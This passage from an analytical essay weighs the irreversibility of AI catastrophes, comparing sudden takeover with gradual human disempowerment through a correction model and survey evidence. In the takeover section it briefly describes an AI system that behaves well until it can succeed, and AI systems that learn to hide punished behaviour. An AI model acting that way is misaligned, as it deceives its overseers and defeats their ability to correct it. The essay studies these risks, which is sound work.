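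Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, describes option value as the value of information that people can use only if they have not yet developed the land. It arises because choosing the better plan in each case is, on average, at least as good as using the plan with the better average result in every case. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since every figure in the table is a plain average.

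Waiting has option value only if people learn something in the meantime. If researchers made no progress by the second period, waiting would be worth no more than preserving the forest for good. Irreversibility is also necessary. If people could restore the logged forest at the start of the second period for less than $60 million, and did so only if the drug existed, logging first would be better than waiting. The case for waiting therefore depends on how much it costs to reverse a mistake, which is consistent with Sunstein's view that irreversibility comes in degrees.

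The speed of the damage matters only if it affects what people can learn in time. Loggers who need ten years to clear the forest could stop in the third year if researchers found the drug. But if the plant dies out once a tenth of the trees are gone, even slow logging gives the researchers only one year.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

Sunstein uses option value to defend his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he describes it as paying a premium to freeze the present situation and keep flexibility while people gather information. For AI, the premium might be the growth a country gives up by keeping people in charge of decisions that AI systems could make more cheaply.

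Sunstein acknowledges that precautions taken under the principle can cause irreversible losses too. Countries that burn less coal may build more nuclear power stations, which carry lasting risks of their own, and they can't recover money spent on equipment that turns out to be unnecessary. If governments slowed AI for ten years and this delayed a cure for a common cancer, the deaths in the meantime would also be irreversible. A government that cites irreversibility as a reason to slow AI therefore still has to compare the size and likelihood of the losses on each side.

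Option value also applies to the decision to take a risk, and doesn't make the resulting loss any larger. Sunstein's other conception of irreversible harm concerns the loss itself. He argues that when people object to the extinction of tigers, they mean that a species is a different kind of good from money, so no payment simply replaces it. He does not claim that such goods are infinitely valuable. Someone could similarly object to relative disempowerment on the grounds that wealth does not replace self-government, and this objection would apply equally whether the loss took a week or fifty years.

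### A model of missed corrections

Keeping an option open is useful only if people notice the danger and manage to respond. A simple model shows how these steps affect sudden and gradual catastrophes. Let *n* be the number of chances for correction, *d* the probability that people detect the harm at each chance, and *c* the probability that they then repair it. Each chance succeeds with probability *dc*. If the chances are independent, the harm goes uncorrected with probability

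(1 − *dc*)*ⁿ*.

A sudden catastrophe may be easy to detect but leave only one chance to respond. A gradual one may offer many chances, but people will probably overlook it each time. The numbers in the next table are illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities for AI.

| Catastrophe | *n* | *d* | *c* | Probability that it goes uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
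| Gradual, repair stays equally hard | 20 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Gradual, repair gets harder | 20 | 0.05 | 0.5 at first, falling by a fifth at each step | 0.88 |

When repair stays equally hard, twenty poor chances to correct a gradual catastrophe are more likely to produce a correction than one good chance to correct a sudden one. With 12 chances or fewer, the gradual catastrophe would be more likely to go uncorrected.

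The ranking reverses when repair gets harder. By the tenth chance, *c* has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.07, so the later chances are almost useless. Even an unlimited number of chances would leave the probability at about 0.88. If *c* falls by only about 5% at each step, the gradual catastrophe still loses its advantage, and the two catastrophes are roughly equally likely to go uncorrected.

The chances may also not be independent. Suppose that half of all societies have institutions that detect the harm with probability 0.1 at each chance, and the other half never detect it. The average is still 0.05, but with *c* constant at 0.5, the probability that the harm goes uncorrected rises from 0.60 to 0.68, because more chances don't help societies whose institutions miss the harm every time.

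The formula assumes that people who detect the harm but fail to repair it must detect it again before their next attempt. Under the more optimistic assumption that they stay alert and keep trying, the probability that the gradual catastrophe goes uncorrected falls from 0.60 to 0.38 when repair stays equally hard, and from 0.88 to 0.72 when it gets harder. In the second case, the gradual catastrophe is about as likely to go uncorrected as the sudden one, and about half of the failures would happen in societies that had noticed the harm but no longer had the power to repair it.

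All these figures belong in the probability *p*, not in the severity of a completed catastrophe.

### Why lost influence might be hard to regain

Whether gradual disempowerment resembles the second or third row of the table depends largely on whether repair gets harder. Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to think repair would get harder.

People's last resorts against employers and governments work because those institutions need people. Workers can strike because employers need their labour, and soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd can bring down a government. Even a dictator has to keep his security forces reasonably loyal. A government with automated police and weapons would have less reason to worry about refusals, and AI surveillance might let it break up a protest before many people had joined. Kulveit and colleagues add that states and ideologies have done enormous harm,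 but those that failed to keep people alive eventually collapsed because they depended on people. A society run by AI systems might not have that limit.

Attempts to repair one institution may also weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income to make up for lost wages. People can again buy what they need, but they depend on the government for money, while the government no longer depends on their taxes. Its leaders could threaten to cut the payments of anyone who opposed them. Giving the government more control over AI-generated media to protect people from manipulation would create a similar problem, because officials could also use that control to decide what people hear.

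Another reason is the loss of skills. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and students to invest less in training even before automation arrives, because AI may soon make what people learn worthless. A country that later wanted to run its courts or hospitals without AI might have too few people who still knew how.

Competition makes it costly for a country to reverse course alone. A country that limits AI gives up some growth, and the more it gives up, the more its companies gain by evading the limits. If other countries don't limit AI, the most powerful economies could end up being those whose citizens have the least influence.

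The decisive moment could also come early. Kulveit and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2002 that choices made soon could commit humanity to a slow loss of its potential. If he is right, people might have useful chances to correct a fifty-year catastrophe only in its first five years. Its effects would be gradual, but it would become irreversible fairly abruptly, like the damage to the forest whose valuable plant dies out in the first year of logging.

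These mechanisms are plausible, but they don't establish how quickly repair would get harder or whether it would ever become impossible. Kulveit and colleagues say that the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised are an open research question. They believe people can still intervene, and their proposals include measuring human influence, requiring human oversight of important decisions and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. If such delegates worked well, better AI might make correction easier over time.

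The relative version may also be easier to reverse than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. In their account, each AI system can follow its instructions while society as a whole drifts away from what people want. A government that still had legal authority over these systems could instruct them to hand decisions back to people. This might be very expensive and require cooperation between countries, but it is at least possible, unlike reversing human extinction. The argument for permanence is stronger for the absolute version, in which people can no longer obtain food or energy, than for a rich society whose AI systems still obey lawful orders.

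### Resistance and conflict

In an August 2026 preprint, Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People who lose their jobs or freedom to AI are likely to organise against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of the same reaction in strikes over AI in the creative industries, hunger strikes, and attempts to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data. He adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise.

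He also doubts that disempowerment would spread evenly around the world. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI. The United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. If countries respond differently, some may keep institutions that others could copy. In the model, detection and repair would then depend less on a single set of institutions.

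Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist the pressure to adopt AI to lose out to those who don't, and they discuss how a government could suppress unrest. Jedlička is right that they say little about how a conflict would develop, but his historical examples don't show that resistance would succeed. He acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. The workers involved also had leverage that future workers might lack, because factories and farms still needed them.

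The main disagreement is therefore about when people would resist. Strikes could still stop the economy if people revolt when AI does a tenth of the work, but if they wait until it does nine tenths, they may be angrier and have much less leverage. Early resistance to job losses would make gradual disempowerment easier to correct, but rising prosperity, which Kulveit and colleagues think could mask the loss of influence, would tend to delay that resistance.

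Conflict could also make the outcome harder to reverse. Jedlička notes that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power and set a society's path for decades or permanently. His paper also discusses technological lock-in, in which costs already paid and the need to coordinate make an early choice hard to undo. In his railway example, Britain settled a dispute between rival track widths by law in 1846, and such choices shaped later railways. If governments and companies build their operations around AI in a similar way, lock-in would support Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion rather than his.

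Jedlička concedes that humans could still lose control permanently, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. He does not estimate how likely any of this is. His criticism is a good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment would go smoothly, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could become permanent.

### Does a sudden takeover leave a second try?

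Engineers usually learn from failure. When a bridge collapses, investigators work out why, and later bridges are safer. After a successful AI takeover, people would be dead or powerless, so nobody could use the lesson. Safety methods would therefore have to work the first time an AI system was capable of taking over.

Tests on weaker systems help, but they may not settle whether the methods will work on a stronger one. A system that can't overpower its makers gains little by trying, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if it could succeed. A system that understood this might behave well until it was strong enough, as Agent-4 does for a time in *AI 2027*. This argument supports a low *n* for the sudden catastrophe, and perhaps a lower *d* than the 0.9 in the table, since people might not detect the takeover until it was complete.

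One reply is that a takeover may follow earlier incidents in which less capable or less patient AI systems try something similar and fail. Suppose there are three such incidents. For each one, people recognise what it means with probability 0.5 and, if they do, respond well enough to prevent the takeover with probability 0.3. The probability that the catastrophe goes uncorrected then falls from 0.73 to about 0.45.

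The Hugging Face breach could be an incident of this kind, but it is hard to say whether OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training counts as repair. A company that fixes only the faults an incident revealed may leave others in place, and an AI system that learns which behaviour people punish might hide that behaviour better. People may also understand a warning and carry on anyway, as the oversight committee does in *AI 2027*.

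Early correction could also come from what Jedlička calls a "social singularity", the point at which people's expectation of extremely powerful AI changes society enough to redirect the technology before such AI exists. A prediction of takeover could then prevent the takeover. If people dread a sudden catastrophe more than a gradual one, they may act earlier to prevent it, which would give them more chances for correction in the case that otherwise offers the fewest. But Jedlička notes that people could also ignore the warnings.

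Gradual disempowerment may also make a sudden takeover more likely. An AI system could more easily seize power in a country that had already handed most of its army, factories and government to AI. Each step of that handover might be reversible when people took it, yet leave them with fewer ways to stop a sudden takeover later.

### Do people care whether extinction is permanent?

Even if people could tell which catastrophes were irreversible, they might not treat permanence as very important. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* by adapting a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills everyone.

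Most participants ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome, 80% of people dying as the next best and 100% dying as the worst. Schubert and colleagues then asked whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. They classed participants who chose the latter as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Going from 80% to 100% adds fewer deaths than going from none to 80%, but it also removes any possibility of recovery.

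The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States to different versions of the experiment. The table shows what share of those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
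| Participants are told to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors recover and humanity has a very long, extremely good future | 77% | 67% |

In every other version, a larger share of people found extinction uniquely bad than in the basic one, though the increase for sterilisation in the United States was not statistically significant. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. When they reminded people that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but not from extinction, many more found extinction uniquely bad. The share rose further when the alternative was a long and happy future, so people also seem to care about how good the lost future would have been.

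The low shares in the basic version don't mean that most people consider permanence irrelevant. Suppose a woman counts the death of each 1% of the population as one unit of harm. The first difference is then 80 units, and the second is 20 units plus whatever value she places on humanity's future. She will choose the second only if she values that future at more than 60 units. If she thought losing it was as bad as half of humanity dying, or 50 units, she would still choose the first.

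The basic version also didn't mention recovery, so some participants may have assumed that civilisation would never recover from losing 80% of its people. Both catastrophes would then seem largely irreversible to them. Participants may also have taken the instruction to "remember to consider" the long-term consequences as a hint about the answer the researchers were interested in, although it also gave them a relevant fact.

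The answers differed greatly between groups. Schubert and colleagues gave the same task to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. They recruited them through social media groups on the subject and through the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Of those who saw the basic version and ranked the outcomes as expected, 86% found extinction uniquely bad. Specialists and laypeople could therefore agree about the probability of an AI catastrophe and still disagree about its severity, because they weigh the lost future differently.

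Every version describes a catastrophe that acts "immediately", so none isolates the effect of speed. The sterilisation version comes closest to a gradual extinction, because people would live out their lives and humanity would end several decades later. More British participants found extinction uniquely bad in that version than in the basic one, perhaps because there were fewer immediate deaths to distract them from the loss of the future. If so, dread would be a less reliable sign of irreversibility, since the mass deaths that make a sudden catastrophe dreadful might also draw attention away from its permanence. But sterilisation differs from killing in many other ways, and participants did not say which of the two extinctions was worse.

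People do recognise what extinction would end when they see a list of reasons why it would be bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that the loss of all human progress was among the reasons participants endorsed most strongly, along with the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. Participants split about evenly between assuming a sudden extinction and assuming a gradual one, so answers to a general question about extinction combine judgments of two quite different events.

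Recognising the loss did not make preventing extinction people's highest priority. American participants in one of the surveys gave a median probability of 5% for extinction this century, but thought it would have to reach 30% before preventing it should be the top priority. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues first asked half of them how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. Thinking about the city lowered their median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but had no detectable effect on how they ranked preventing extinction against healthcare, education and other current concerns.
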